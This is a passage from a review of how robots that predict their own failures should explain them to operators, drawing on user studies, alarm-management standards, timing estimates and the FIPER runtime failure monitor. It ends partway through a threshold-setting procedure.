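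Fifty-five people, none of whom had worked physically with a robot before, worked with a Baxter robot to fill a shelf. The person laid out household objects on a table, and the robot was supposed to pick each one up, carry it and place it on the shelf. Over four rounds of four objects each, the robot failed on nine objects. Some didn't fit its gripper, some were too heavy for its arm, and some belonged on a lower shelf that it couldn't reach. Participants didn't know beforehand that the robot would fail.

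After each failure the robot acted out the problem, shook its head and spoke. There were three levels of explanation:

- **Short:** the failed action and a request, as in "I can't carry the object" followed by "Carry it for me".
- **Middle:** the same with the cause, for example that the object was too heavy for the robot's arm.
- **Full:** the last successful step, the failed action and its cause, with a more specific request.

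*User Study Exploring the Role of Explanation of Failures by Robots* (2023) gives more detail on the procedure. When the robot handed an object back, it opened its gripper as soon as it detected a pull of 3 newtons, about the weight of 300 grams. If the person didn't solve the problem, the robot repeated its request up to five times and then went on to the next object. A hidden experimenter controlled these repetitions.

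In the first round, everyone solved the picking failures whatever the robot told them. It's easy to see that a robot that can't pick up a box needs someone to hand it over. But when the robot failed to place an object, only 2 of the 11 people who heard the short message (18%) put it where it belonged, compared with 20 of the 33 who heard the full one (61%). Khanna and colleagues suspect that the others understood that the robot couldn't place the object but not why, and so put it on the upper shelf.

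This is the best evidence that explanations change what people physically do, but the full message also gave a better instruction, asking people to put the object in the place that the robot couldn't reach. Either the reason or the instruction could have produced the gain. Later rounds partly separate these effects, because the middle message gave the reason without the location. It led to success rates of 45% (five of eleven people) and 36% (four), between the short message's 18% (two) and the full message's 73% (eight). The reason alone probably helped somewhat, but the numbers are small.

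In the first round, people solved carrying failures less often with the middle message (55%) than with the short one (82%) or the full one (97%). Khanna and colleagues take this as a sign that extra information can get in the way when it doesn't point to a solution. That may be true, but the gap between the short and middle messages was only three people, and in rounds 3 and 4 everyone who received the middle message solved the carrying failures.

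### Can the robot stop explaining after a while?

People don't want to hear the same long explanation repeatedly during a shift, so Khanna and colleagues also tested whether a robot can start with full explanations and then shorten them, which is one way of adapting the detail to the listener. For one group, the robot explained less in each round and gave no spoken explanation in the last. For another, it went straight from the full message to the short one. The table shows how many of the 11 people in each group solved the placing failure.

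| Explanation over the four rounds | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Always short | 2 | 2 |
| Always middle | 5 | 4 |
| Always full | 8 | 8 |
| Full, middle, short, none | 2 | 5 |
| Full, then always short | 4 | 7 |

The researchers concluded that shortening the explanation works about as well as keeping it full. This seems too optimistic for placing failures. In round 3, eight people succeeded when they always got full explanations, compared with two when the explanations were gradually shortened. We calculate that a difference that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time, without correcting for the number of comparisons. The paper is also inconsistent about round 4. According to the text, the gradual group's performance fell once the explanations stopped, but in the table the number of people in that group who succeeded at placing rose from two to five.

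The people who always heard the short message met the same failure repeatedly, but no more of them solved it in the last round than in the first. Practice alone didn't teach them where the object belonged, presumably because the robot never told them they had got it wrong. Operators who regularly clear a fault the wrong way and see the robot restart may not learn from experience either.

### Admitting a failure without knowing the cause

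A robot often can't tell what went wrong. Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, tested whether it helps if the robot admits the failure anyway. Each of 54 people solved six large tangram puzzles with a one-armed robot, which failed in the second, fourth and sixth puzzles. It either froze for 15 seconds, put a triangle in the wrong slot, or didn't close its gripper far enough and carried on as if it were holding a piece.

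After a failure, the robot showed one of three levels of awareness. With no awareness, it continued without comment. With partial awareness, it apologised, said something might have gone wrong and asked the person to fix any mistakes. With full awareness, it named the mistake, apologised, and corrected wrong placements and failed grasps itself.

Average trust fell from 6.7 out of 7 before any failure to 5.7 after the first one. After wrong placements and failed grasps, people trusted the robot significantly more if it admitted the failure, but the vague admission did about as well as the specific one. When the robot froze, its response made no significant difference to trust. The statistical tests don't support the claim in the paper's discussion that admitting to a freeze lowered trust.

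The study doesn't show that a vague message is good enough. Full awareness combined a reason with a repair, so the study can't isolate the effect of the reason. It also measured only trust and perceived intelligence, not whether people found or fixed the problem. And the people at the table could see for themselves that a triangle was in the wrong slot, which they couldn't do with a failed force sensor.

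The interviews give more detail on how people react when a robot fails without explaining why. One participant recalled being "very lost and unsure whether to help or not". Another saw the robot misplace a piece and concluded that they themselves had misread the puzzle. In a dangerous job, an operator could likewise notice a real problem and dismiss it as their own mistake.

Tabatabaei and colleagues also compared robots that repeated one kind of failure with robots that failed in a different way each time. After the second failure, people rated the varied robot as less intelligent, but the difference had disappeared by the third, and trust didn't differ significantly. The researchers suggest that people may see a recurring fault as contained and a mixture of faults as a general breakdown. That is a plausible account of how people think, but the impression is a poor guide to risk, because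 a gripper that drops a load three times for the same reason is no safer than one that drops it for three different reasons.

### Trust is a poor measure of how well people cope

Trust ratings appear throughout this research, partly because they are easy to collect, but they often don't change in line with performance. In the shelf experiment, success at placing objects rose from 18% to 61% with the full explanation, yet people's satisfaction with the explanations didn't differ significantly. In *Error recovery in wearable robotic Co-Grasping*, participants wore a robotic device that helped them grip objects but sometimes made errors. Their trust in the device fell significantly, even though they recovered from most of the errors and showed no significant change in objects dropped, time taken or reported effort.

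After a failure, what a robot does next seems to affect trust at least as much as what it says. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026), people watched videos of a robot picking up and placing objects. They then bet on either the robot's success or a fair coin toss, and a lost bet cost them $2 of their pay. A robot that failed and then succeeded in the same video did as well in these bets as one that had simply succeeded. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) reports similar results for construction-style tasks. Trust rose quickly after a success and dropped sharply after a failure, and the robot's apologies partly restored it. Pessimistic participants cared more about whether the robot corrected itself.

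If one success can restore trust after a failure, higher trust after an explanation doesn't mean that people have understood the fault. Higher trust may not be desirable either, since a persuasive explanation from an unreliable robot could encourage people to rely on it too much. We therefore treat the trust results as evidence about whether people will accept a robot, and use other evidence to judge safety.

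### Predictions can help without a reason

In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) measured what people did after a prediction. Their 155 online participants guided a simulated robot across a mostly dark map with hidden craters, and falling into one ended the task. They could steer the robot themselves, let it drive or abort the mission. They started each task with five bonus points, which were worth money. They lost all five if the robot fell into a crater, three if they aborted, and a tenth of a point for each step they steered manually.

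Before some tasks, the robot reported how confident it was of reaching the goal, on a five-step scale from "very bad" to "very good". It based this rating on 100 simulated runs over the same map and didn't explain it. People failed significantly less often when they got these ratings, and they aborted more missions. Their reported trust rose slightly, but not significantly.

The better outcome came partly from people stopping in time, which is encouraging for failure prediction. But a forecast without an explanation was enough, so the result is less encouraging for explanation. The outcome was also more strongly associated with good driving by the robot (0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1) than with the reports (0.22).

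The forecasts came before the task, when nobody was in a hurry. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir later noted in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (2024) that such a forecast quickly goes out of date if the surroundings change. They built a version that updates during the task whenever the robot's observations stop matching its predictions. They tried it with a human supervisor only in a small demonstration, so we don't know whether people make better decisions with it.

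Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, tested people during a task. Their robot explored unfamiliar terrain while a remote supervisor could help by marking points for it to drive to. One version called for help according to fixed rules, for example when it had moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds. Another had learned from past missions to call when it was unlikely to make progress alone and help was likely to be useful. In a study with a physical robot, the learned version explored more per alert, raised fewer unnecessary alerts and gave the supervisor a lower workload than the fixed-rule version. The software learned when to ask for help but did not learn what to tell the supervisor.

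These two studies suggest a stricter test for explanations: whether they add anything to a well-timed, accurate warning. Most of the experiments above compared an explanation with silence or with a statement like "I could not complete my task." Plant managers deciding whether to pay for explanations would want to know the result of the stricter test, but none of these studies ran it.

### From screws to suspended loads

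The finding most likely to carry over to the worker under the housing is that people need to hear the cause of a failure, not just the name of the failed action. It appeared with videos and a simulated kitchen, and to some extent with a real robot, and danger doesn't change what an explanation means. The effect could well be smaller, though, because operators have their own work to attend to, unlike people watching a video. In *Operators and their human–robot interdependencies*, a study of production workers who used robots on the job, 5 of 15 operators failed the most basic part of a test of situation awareness. They had trouble noticing key elements of what was going on around them, so they might also miss an explanation.

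The spoken messages from these experiments would also take too long in the first moments after an alarm. Khanna and colleagues' full explanation for a heavy object has 32 words, which takes about 13 seconds at an ordinary speaking speed of 150 words a minute. Even the nine-word version takes more than three and a half seconds, and the grip on the housing gives way after three. The results therefore apply only once the worker has moved clear.

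Some people still got it wrong after a good explanation. In the shelf experiment, 39% of those who heard the full message failed to solve the first placing problem. In the screw experiment, 27% of the answers were wrong even with the proactive message. An object on the wrong shelf does no harm, but if a quarter or more of operators misunderstood which part of a jammed machine could still move, someone would eventually be seriously injured.

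Another gap is that the robot never raised a false alarm in the experiments on explanations by LeMasurier, Das, Khanna, Tabatabaei and their colleagues. A monitor like the one in the handover example would mostly be explaining false alarms, and people might start to ignore its explanations as well as its alarms. We can't tell from laboratory results on true failures whether they would.

Danger may make people listen more carefully, or it may make them freeze or grab at a falling part before they have understood anything. Research is moving towards more realistic settings. *RFM-HRI* (2026), for example, records how people react when a robot that fetches medical items fails, and how they would like it to recover, though in a controlled experiment without patients. In *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 104 experiments on human-AI teams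 and found a shift since 2020 towards applied settings with higher stakes. They still call for more studies that follow teams over time in real workplaces. For robots that predict their own failures, such a study would have to record whether operators isolate the power, reach in or restart the machine, and the experiments so far have measured none of these.

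## What should the explanation tell the operator?

A message about a predicted failure could cover at least eight things: what will fail, the cause, who or what is in danger, how much time is left, the monitor's confidence level, what the robot will do by itself, what the operator should do, and where not to stand or reach. Nobody can take in all eight in three seconds. To decide which to keep, it helps to ask whether a different answer for that item would change what someone does.

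### Eight items and the decisions they serve

Naming what will fail helps the worker decide how to move. A step to the side may be enough if a gripper is about to drop a part, but if a jammed arm is about to spring free, the worker has to get out of its reach.

The cause matters a little later, when someone has to decide whether to wipe the housing, fetch a hoist or call a technician. It also has the best experimental support of the eight, because people in the studies by Das, Khanna and their colleagues mostly did better with messages that included it.

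A supervisor in charge of six robots needs to know who is in danger and which robot to deal with first. The worker under the housing already knows who is in danger, but a colleague crouching behind the bench may be in danger too and not know it, having not heard the warning.

The time left before the failure determines whether the worker can try to fix the problem or can only get away. With a minute's notice, the worker could roll a stand under the housing, but three seconds allow only escape. An exact countdown is less useful than it looks, because it may tempt somebody to tighten one last bolt, and the monitor's estimate could easily be off by a second.

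Confidence involves two probabilities, the chance that the housing will drop and the chance that the stated cause is right. The worker should get clear at every alarm regardless of the first, though a supervisor might use it when deciding whether to halt the line. If the second shows that oil is likely but a sensor fault is possible, a technician should check the sensor before anyone relies on a firmer grip.

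To approach a robot safely, people also need to know what it will do by itself. A motionless arm may be waiting for a restart command, or it may be about to lower its load. Verena Szojak of the Austrian research centre Pro²Future studied people who thought aloud while assembling a bicycle with a six-joint robot arm. Pro²Future's *Insights from HRI 2026* (2026) reports that participants needed continuous feedback on the arm's current state. They preferred guidance on their immediate situation to general explanations of the system, and found short text cues and light signals easiest to use. These findings come from interviews and comments, so they indicate what people want but don't measure how many errors such feedback and guidance would prevent.

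An instruction is the most direct thing to tell the operator, and in an emergency it is probably the only part of the explanation worth speaking aloud. The case for instructions is weaker when there is more time. *Comparing levels and types of situational awareness* (Daronnat, 2022) found that descriptive explanations had a more positive effect on participants than prescriptive ones. This may be because a description lets people notice when the usual instruction doesn't fit.

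Designers can easily forget to tell the operator where not to stand or reach, and leaving this out can make the rest of the message dangerous. For example, an operator who follows the instruction "Wipe the pads" puts their fingers between two jaws that can still close.

### What control rooms and military simulators already use

Chemical plants and refineries have dealt with a similar problem for decades. Two closely related standards, ISA-18.2 in the United States and IEC 62682 internationally, cover it. As exida's *Alarm Management* explains, an alarm must indicate to the operator a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition that requires a timely response. A signal meant for an engineer or manager therefore isn't an alarm, and neither is a notice that a pump has stopped during normal operation. By this definition, a robot that drops a bracket and can safely pick it up again should log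 the event without alerting the operator.

Before an alarm goes into use, a team has to justify it in a step the industry calls rationalization. According to Chemical Processing's *Avoid the Domino Effect*, people from operations, process control, maintenance and safety record the basis for each alarm, the consequence of the deviation, the expected action, the time available to respond and the priority. Companies must also define which alarms need written response procedures and what the procedures should contain, such as the cause, consequence and corrective action listed in exida's *Alarm response procedures more than just a good idea*. The exida article also says that operators must have ready access to the procedures.

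In a well-run plant, most of the explanation is prepared before anything goes wrong, so the alarm itself can be short. Robot builders could likewise prepare a page for each fault they can foresee, such as oil, excess weight or a faulty sensor, but this won't work for faults nobody thought of.

However, the order of events needs to change. In IEC (2014), the first edition of the international standard, the operator detects a problem, diagnoses it and then responds. The worker under the housing has to respond first and diagnose the problem once their arms are safe.

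The other scheme, the situation-awareness-based agent transparency model, comes from research on military robots. Chen and colleagues proposed it in 2014 to describe three levels of information a machine should reveal about its decisions. Level 1 is its current state, goals and plans. Level 2 is its reasoning, including the constraints it considered. Level 3 is what it expects to happen, including the likelihood of success and any uncertainty.

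The two schemes cover different parts of the list:

| Item | Decision it serves | Alarm standards | Transparency model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What will fail | Which way to move | Abnormal condition | Level 3 |
| Cause | How to fix it | Cause | Level 2, roughly |
| Who or what is in danger | Whom to warn, which robot comes first | Consequence and priority | Level 3 |
| Time left | Escape or repair | Time to respond | Level 3, in part |
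| Confidence | What to check before restarting | No direct counterpart | Level 3 |
| What the robot will do | Whether to approach | No direct counterpart | Level 1 |
| What the operator should do | What to do first | Expected action | Not in the original model |
| Where not to stand or reach | Where to put body and hands | No separate entry | No separate entry |

Level 2 only roughly matches the cause because it covers the machine's reasoning. "The part crept half a millimetre" belongs to that reasoning, but the worker needs to hear about the oil. It makes sense that the entries for where to stand are empty, since a control-room operator sits far from the pump and a soldier directing robot vehicles from a screen is out of their reach.

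### More levels usually helped, but one extra detail undid the benefit

*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) reviews three series of experiments on the model, all in simulations. In one series, people watched for threats while keeping track of a robot that carried a squad's supplies. They understood the robot's reasons and forecast its actions better when the display included its predictions as well as its reasons than when it left the predictions out. Also showing how uncertain the robot was brought no further gain.

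A second series used RoboLeader, a software agent that advised people guiding a convoy. The barest version only recommended a new route. Another version added a reason, such as "Dense fog ahead". The fullest version also gave the age of the information, as in "Dense fog ahead, 1 hour".

When people knew little about the alternative route, the reason by itself improved their choices and made them less likely to accept recommendations uncritically. Adding the time to the reason made them do about as badly as having no reason. The researchers suspect that the time was hard to interpret. "1 hour" could mean either how old the report was or how far away the fog was. In a follow-up where people had information about both routes, the reasons hurt those prone to complacency more than they helped anyone.

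The third series is the most favourable to full explanations. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado and colleagues had people choose between two plans for unmanned vehicles. The agent recommended the wrong plan in three missions out of eight. People were best at accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice when the display covered all three levels, and they took no longer to decide. When Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment with a slightly different display, people again decided best with the fullest version, but they took significantly longer.

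Telling people how confident the system is has helped less on its own. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students chose vehicles for missions with advice that was right 75% of the time. A fuller display of the system's calculations made them faster and more accurate, but the accuracy improved only because they accepted more of the correct advice. They did not catch more of the errors. Some also saw whether the system was "somewhat" or "highly" confident, which they had learned meant 60% and 90%. This label made no overall difference. When the system was somewhat confident, people rejected more bad advice but also more good advice.

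Based on these results, we would include the reason and the expected outcome whenever the operator has time to read them, and leave out any detail that could plausibly be read two ways. The case for showing confidence is weak, except where a low value would prompt the operator to make a specific check. However, the participants were judging advice on a screen, and none of them had to move out of the way of a physical hazard.

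### Spending three seconds

The students in that last study had up to 25 seconds for each decision. Under the housing, a message can affect what the worker does in time only if

lead time > system delay + time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act

The table applies this to three kinds of warning. The figures are assumptions for someone who is holding a wrench and has practised the response, and a plant would have to measure its own. Speech takes 0.4 seconds per word, as before.

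| Step | Familiar tone | "Arms out!" | Nine-word sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| System delay | 0.2 s | 0.2 s | 0.2 s |
| Notice | 0.5 s | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
| Understand | 0.2 s | 0.8 s | 3.6 s |
| Decide | 0.2 s | 0.2 s | 0.2 s |
| Pull both arms out | 1.0 s | 1.0 s | 1.0 s |
| **Total** | **2.1 s** | **2.7 s** | **5.5 s** |
| **Left out of 3 s** | **0.9 s** | **0.3 s** | **−2.5 s** |

If the grip gives way half a second earlier than predicted, the tone still works, but the two words take too long. The housing takes another third of a second to fall, but relying on that time would be reckless.

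Everything except listening takes 1.9 seconds, so the worker can hear at most 2.5 × (lead time − 1.9) words before having to move, with the lead time in seconds. That allows two words for a lead time of three seconds and 20 words for ten. Only the words that the worker must hear before starting to move count towards this limit. A long message that begins with "Arms out!" can get the worker moving as quickly as those two words alone, provided that the worker doesn't wait for the end.

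The tone is fastest only for people who know what it means. A worker who needs one extra second to work that out will react too late. *Creating a Framework for a User-Friendly Cobot Failure Management in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Klein, Huch and colleagues, 2024) found, in a study with 35 apprentices at the robot maker KUKA, that designers shouldn't assume a signal explains itself. The apprentices screwed brackets to a panel while a robot arm behind it held the nuts. A ring of light on the arm changed from green to red when something went wrong, and a tablet gave the cause and instructions.

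About 86% of participants noticed the light, but only a third correctly explained the colours. The panel partly hid the arm, which probably made the light less useful. At the first failure, 79% didn't turn to the tablet until a researcher pointed it out, but at the second, everyone went straight to it. A single practice failure helped a great deal in getting people to use the tablet, and it takes only a few minutes per worker.

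Robot studies rarely put people under this much time pressure. The closest evidence comes from studies of cars that drive themselves under certain conditions and alert the driver to take over when they reach their limits. Researchers distinguish the time the driver needs to take over (the takeover time) from the time the car allows (the time budget). *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, 2025) reviews work on both and describes knowing how much time is enough as vital for safety and comfort.

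Extra information in a takeover request can make people feel better informed when they aren't. In *Investigating the Design of Information Presentation in Take-Over Requests in Automated Vehicles*, Colley, Gruler and colleagues (2021) compared eight displays with a request that had none, in an online study of 225 people. Participants gave higher subjective ratings with the displays, but abstract information didn't improve their objective awareness of the situation.

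In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft gave people either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject advice on unmanned vehicles. Both deadlines are much longer than the three seconds the worker has. A fuller explanation made people's decisions more accurate, but it didn't reduce the harm done by the shorter deadline.

Two ideas from driving research would help at the workstation. *An Educational Human Machine Interface Providing Request-to-Intervene Trigger and Reason Explanation* (Matsuo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the hesitation drivers may feel when they see several possible triggers for a takeover request at once in complex traffic. Its interface explains the trigger and the reason to teach drivers the system's limits, so that they understand later requests better. *When there is no rush to take over* tests requests in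 three stages (information, warning and command) for freeway exits, where the car can predict well ahead that it will need the driver. A robot that detects its grip margin shrinking over several minutes could also use all three stages, but the three-second creep leaves time only for the command.

For the housing, the tone should mean that a load is about to fall and that the worker should pull their arms out and not try to catch it. The worker learns this beforehand by practising. Paint on the floor can mark the drop zone, and a light can stay red until it is safe to approach. The warning can leave out the time left and the chance of a drop, because neither changes what the worker does. The cause and the robot's next movement can wait until the worker is clear, and should then appear on a screen that the worker can read without stepping back under the load.

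### Coworkers, supervisors and technicians

The worker beside the robot needs to know what to do first, then the likely cause in everyday words and a safe way to deal with it. The supervisor, who may be in another room, needs to decide which station to go to and whether to send help. A useful message for the supervisor could be "Station 4: load slipping, worker inside the drop zone, robot lowering the load." If the same fault has occurred three times that day, the supervisor should know that too, since three oily housings, unlike one, suggest a problem with the supplier or the washing line.

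A maintenance engineer needs evidence that would clutter the other readers' screens: the force and creep traces, the threshold, the software version, and the other causes the monitor evaluated. The process industry's definition of an alarm already separates these readers, because it excludes information meant for an engineer or technician. In a small workshop, all three readers may be the same person, who should get the worker's message first and the rest on request.

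*Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) describes a robot that patrols the rehabilitation unit of a healthcare facility and sends an alert to every staff member's phone if it finds a patient on the floor or has an internal failure. Staff who want an explanation can then open a separate interface. Keeping the explanation separate seems sensible for a fallen patient, because the nurse has to go there whatever the reason. With a robot fault, the nurse may need to know before arriving whether the robot can still move, so the alert should include that.

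At home, there may be no technician, so the person who needs the robot's help also has to decide what to do about it. Love, Bermejo and colleagues (2026), in *When to explain*, asked caregivers what a home robot should do, built one that fetches objects and explains its failures, and tested it with eight older adults. In general, the participants wanted short, direct explanations that didn't interrupt them. When something failed, they needed more detail and something they could act on. Their preferences also changed with the circumstances, so a setting chosen when the robot is delivered may not suit them for long.

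*RFM-HRI*, the experiment with a robot that fetches medical items, found a broadly similar result. About 64% of the participants preferred the robot to explain its failure in words, and preferences didn't differ significantly between types of failure. This supports giving all messages a common format but not the same content, since people who always want a spoken explanation may still need to hear about oil one time and a broken sensor the next.

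### Can the robot tell when it has said too little?

A robot could also adjust how much detail it gives based on how the listener reacts. *Adapting Robot's Explanation for Failures Based on Observed Human Behavior* (Naoum, Khanna and colleagues, 2025) uses recordings of the shelf-filling experiment to build a predictor of confusion.

The researchers first needed to know who had been confused. Software rated how confused each face looked, from 0 to 1, while the robot failed, while it explained, and while it asked for help. They counted a person as confused if the score was above 0.7 during the request, or if it had risen by at least 0.05 and didn't come back down. Many people who looked puzzled during the explanation no longer did once they heard what to do. Most of those counted as confused became confused when the robot asked for help.

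They then trained a model to predict this state before the robot explained anything. Its inputs were the failed action, whether the explanation was about to get shorter, and the person's expressions, gaze and gestures, both now and at the last failure of the same kind. The robot would start with a full explanation and apply the following rule at each later failure:

1. Predict whether a shorter explanation would confuse the person. If not, shorten it by one level.
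2. If it would, predict whether the current level would also confuse them. If so, add a level.
3. Otherwise, keep the current level.

The model was right 89.5% of the time on people it hadn't seen in training, 10 percentage points better than always answering "not confused". Only 20.5% of the cases involved confusion, so that answer would be right 79.5% of the time.

Naoum and colleagues then compared the rule's suggestions with what happened in the recordings. In 50 of the 56 cases where the rule called for more detail, the person was confused. In 47 of the 49 cases where it called for less and the robot had given less, the person wasn't confused. But the robot never increased the detail in the original experiment, so we don't know whether more would have resolved the confusion. The software also judged confusion from faces, and the predictor used many of the same facial measurements. A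 test with new people would have to measure whether they put the object in the right place.

In dangerous work, we would let such a system adjust only the explanation that comes after the operator has escaped. The first alarm should be identical every time, because people react faster to an alarm they recognize. The camera may also have a poor view of someone who is wearing safety glasses and looking up at a bolt. And a calm face doesn't prove understanding, as the overconfident viewers in LeMasurier's screw experiment showed.

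Letting people ask for more explanation, for example with a "why?" button, is simpler and doesn't burden those who don't want it. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) reports a questionnaire about a kitchen robot in which 33 people were more likely to want an explanation the more the robot's behaviour surprised them.

Letting operators choose how much detail they see may not improve their decisions. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025), people chose the level of detail for each mission. They chose the higher level 41% of the time, mostly for missions that seemed difficult, and decided no more accurately than with a fixed level. They didn't ask for more detail when the stakes were raised. Operators therefore shouldn't have to press a button to see facts that could prevent an injury, such as that the jaws can still close.

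### Showing the limits on the objects themselves

Augmented reality (AR) overlays graphics on a person's view of the room, so it can mark an exact spot that would be awkward to describe in words. Wang, Kari and Abtahi (2026), in *Explainable OOHRI*, built a system in which the user wears a headset and drags a virtual copy of an object to where the robot should put it. If the robot can't put the object there, the copy turns red and a tag shows the reason, such as "Too high to reach".

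The system gets these reasons by comparing the object with the robot. A vision-language model, a neural network that answers questions about images, estimates the object's size, weight and other properties from pictures. The system then checks whether the object is within the robot's reach, fits its gripper and is light enough to lift. The user can accept a suggested workaround, move an obstacle, help by hand, or tell the robot to try anyway.

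All 14 people in the user study completed their tasks and agreed that the display helped them understand what the robots couldn't do. The study used no physical robot and had no comparison group, and four of the participants needed extra technical help. In separate tests, the graphics were 7.5 centimetres out of place on average until the user recalibrated them. An error of that size hardly matters for a book on a shelf, but it matters when someone's hand is near a robot's closing jaw, because it is several times the width of a finger.

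Wang and colleagues also report that the vision-language model can misjudge properties that aren't visible, such as the weight of an opaque bottle. A housing with a forgotten fixture inside poses the same problem, so a scale would be safer than a camera.

At the workstation, AR would be most useful before the lift and after the escape. A tag reading "too heavy" before the robot picks up the housing would remove the need for an alarm. Afterwards, the headset could shade the drop zone and the parts that can still move. During the three seconds, AR would add little to a tone, and its average delay of 0.23 seconds would use up a quarter of the worker's margin.

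### One prediction in four versions

Suppose that the monitor expects the housing to slip and attributes this to oil. The robot could announce it in any of these ways:

| Version | Message | Speaking time |
|---|---|---|
| Bare alarm | A loud, distinctive tone | None |
| Instruction | "Arms out!" | 0.8 s |
| Instruction and cause | "Arms out! The housing is slipping because its left side is oily." | 4.8 s |
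| Full message | "Arms out! The housing will probably drop within three seconds because its left side is oily. I am gripping harder and will lower it onto the stand. Stay behind the yellow line until it is down. Then switch off and lock the power before you wipe the housing and both pads." | 20.4 s |

The bare alarm works best for the first three seconds if the worker has practised with it. It is useless to a visitor, and once the robot has stopped, nobody can tell from the alarm what to do next.

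"Arms out!" works for the visitor too, but only just, and they must understand the language and hear it over the machines. At this workstation, we would play the tone first and the words straight after it, which would serve both people.

The cause comes after the instruction, so adding it needn't slow the escape. But the monitor may detect only the creep, not its cause. In that case the robot should report "cause unknown", because a wrong guess of "oily" would lead the worker to wipe a housing that is actually four kilograms too heavy.

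The full message contains nearly everything on the list but takes too long to say aloud. The robot has only said "The housing will probably drop" when the grip gives way, and the three seconds have passed by the time it says "three seconds". The worker needs the second half of the message a moment later, so it should go on a screen outside the drop zone, without the countdown or the "probably". The promise to grip harder should appear only if the robot has checked its grip without using the force sensor, because the robot can't keep that promise if the sensor is faulty.

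## How does a robot predict that it is about to fail?

The full message about the oily housing is possible only if the monitor can identify the oil, and most of the recent monitors can't. They turn what the robot senses into a number and raise an alarm when the number gets too high, so how much anyone can explain afterwards depends on what the number measures.

Nearly all of them follow the same steps:

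1. The software reads an input, such as camera images, joint positions, the movements the policy plans to make, or values from inside the policy's neural network.
2. It condenses the input into a score that should rise as failure becomes more likely, and updates the score throughout the run.
3. It compares the score with a threshold, which engineers usually set from past successful runs.
4. It raises the alarm if the score is above the threshold.

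Unlike the assumption checkers in the screw experiment, these monitors can react to failures that nobody foresaw, but they give much less information about the cause.

### Unfamiliar scenes and undecided movements

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, a monitor for robots that learn by imitating people. Such a robot looks at the latest images, generates a short sequence of movements, carries out the first few and then plans again. Its planning is partly random, so it can generate different sequences from the same images. FIPER calculates two scores.

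The first measures how unfamiliar the scene is. A neural network with fixed random weights turns the policy's encoding of the scene into a list of numbers. A second network learns to reproduce those numbers, using successful runs only. It does this well for scenes like the ones it has trained on and badly for others. The score is the distance between the two outputs:

unfamiliarity = ‖f(o) − g(o)‖

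where o is the observation, g the fixed network and f the trained one.

The second score measures how uncertain the policy is. FIPER has the policy generate a batch of movement sequences from the same observation, sorts the predicted gripper positions at each step into bins, and calculates their entropy. The entropy is low when the positions fall into a few bins and high when they scatter over many. Two equally full bins give an entropy of 1 bit, and sixteen give 4 bits. FIPER doesn't rely on the spread of the positions alone because it can be misleading. If half the sequences pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the spread is large even though both routes are fine. The score is the sum of the entropies for all the steps in the planned sequence.

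FIPER sums each score over a short window of recent steps so that one odd image doesn't set off the alarm. It raises the alarm only if both sums exceed their thresholds. Römer and colleagues require both because either can be high in a run that succeeds. A policy may successfully handle a block of an unfamiliar size, and it may briefly generate differing actions because the people it imitated did the task in different ways.

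Researchers tested FIPER on five tasks: sorting blocks, stacking blocks, pushing a T-shaped piece into place, folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair. They provoked failures by changing conditions such as the size of the blocks and the starting position of the rope. FIPER predicted 91% of the failures but also raised a false alarm in 35% of the successful runs. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures it predicted and the share of successful runs in which it raised no alarm, was 78%. This average ranged from 66% for sorting blocks to 96% for pushing the chair.

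At the handover station from the earlier example, where 10 of every 1,000 handovers would fail, a monitor with these rates would raise about nine true alarms and 350 false ones.

The scores give a little information about why the robot might fail. A high first score indicates that the scene is unfamiliar, and a high second score indicates that the policy has no clear plan. An engineer could use this to decide what training data to collect. But the worker under the housing would learn nothing about the oil, which the cameras can't see. Both scores could easily stay low until the housing started to creep.

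### When either score is enough

Römer and colleagues also tried raising the alarm when either score was too high. They combined each rule with three kinds of threshold: a constant value, a conformal band that changes during the run, and a simpler threshold that also changes during the run, which produced the 91% figure.

| Rule | Threshold | Failures caught | False alarms in successful runs | Average time of alarm, as share of maximum run length |
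|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores | Constant | 59% | 13% | 45% |
| Both scores | Conformal band | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Both scores | Simple time-varying | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Either score | Constant | 93% | 57% | 20% |
| Either score | Conformal band | 98% | 82% | 8% |
| Either score | Simple time-varying | 100% | 95% | 2% |

They suggest the "either" rule for situations where a failure could directly endanger people or damage expensive objects, arguing that a missed or late alarm then does far more harm than an unnecessary one. With the constant threshold, switching from "both" to "either" raises the share of failures caught from 59% to 93%, and the alarm comes much sooner. They recommend the constant threshold for the "either" rule because the other thresholds flag almost every run.

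The case for the "either" rule is weaker when the alternative is the "both" rule with the simple threshold. "Either" then mainly gives earlier warning. It catches only two more failures in every hundred, and it raises false alarms from 35% to 57%.

Whether that is a good trade depends on what the alarm does. If it slows the robot arm, a false alarm delays production by a few seconds. If it signals a worker to pull both arms out, the worker will have to do so in more than half of all successful runs and will probably start ignoring it. It might be sensible to use the "either" rule for slowing the robot and a stricter rule for the tone. The "either" rule also makes an alarm slightly easier to explain, since the software can report which of the two scores set it off.

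### Working out a threshold from 99 successful runs

Conformal prediction, which Thumm and colleagues used to set the size of their safety spheres, can also set an alarm threshold. Suppose that engineers at the housing station have recorded 99 successful runs and want false alarms in at most 5% of future successful runs. For a constant threshold, they do the following:

1. Calculate the monitor's score throughout each run and write down the highest value it reaches.
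2. Sort the 99 highest values from smallest to largest.
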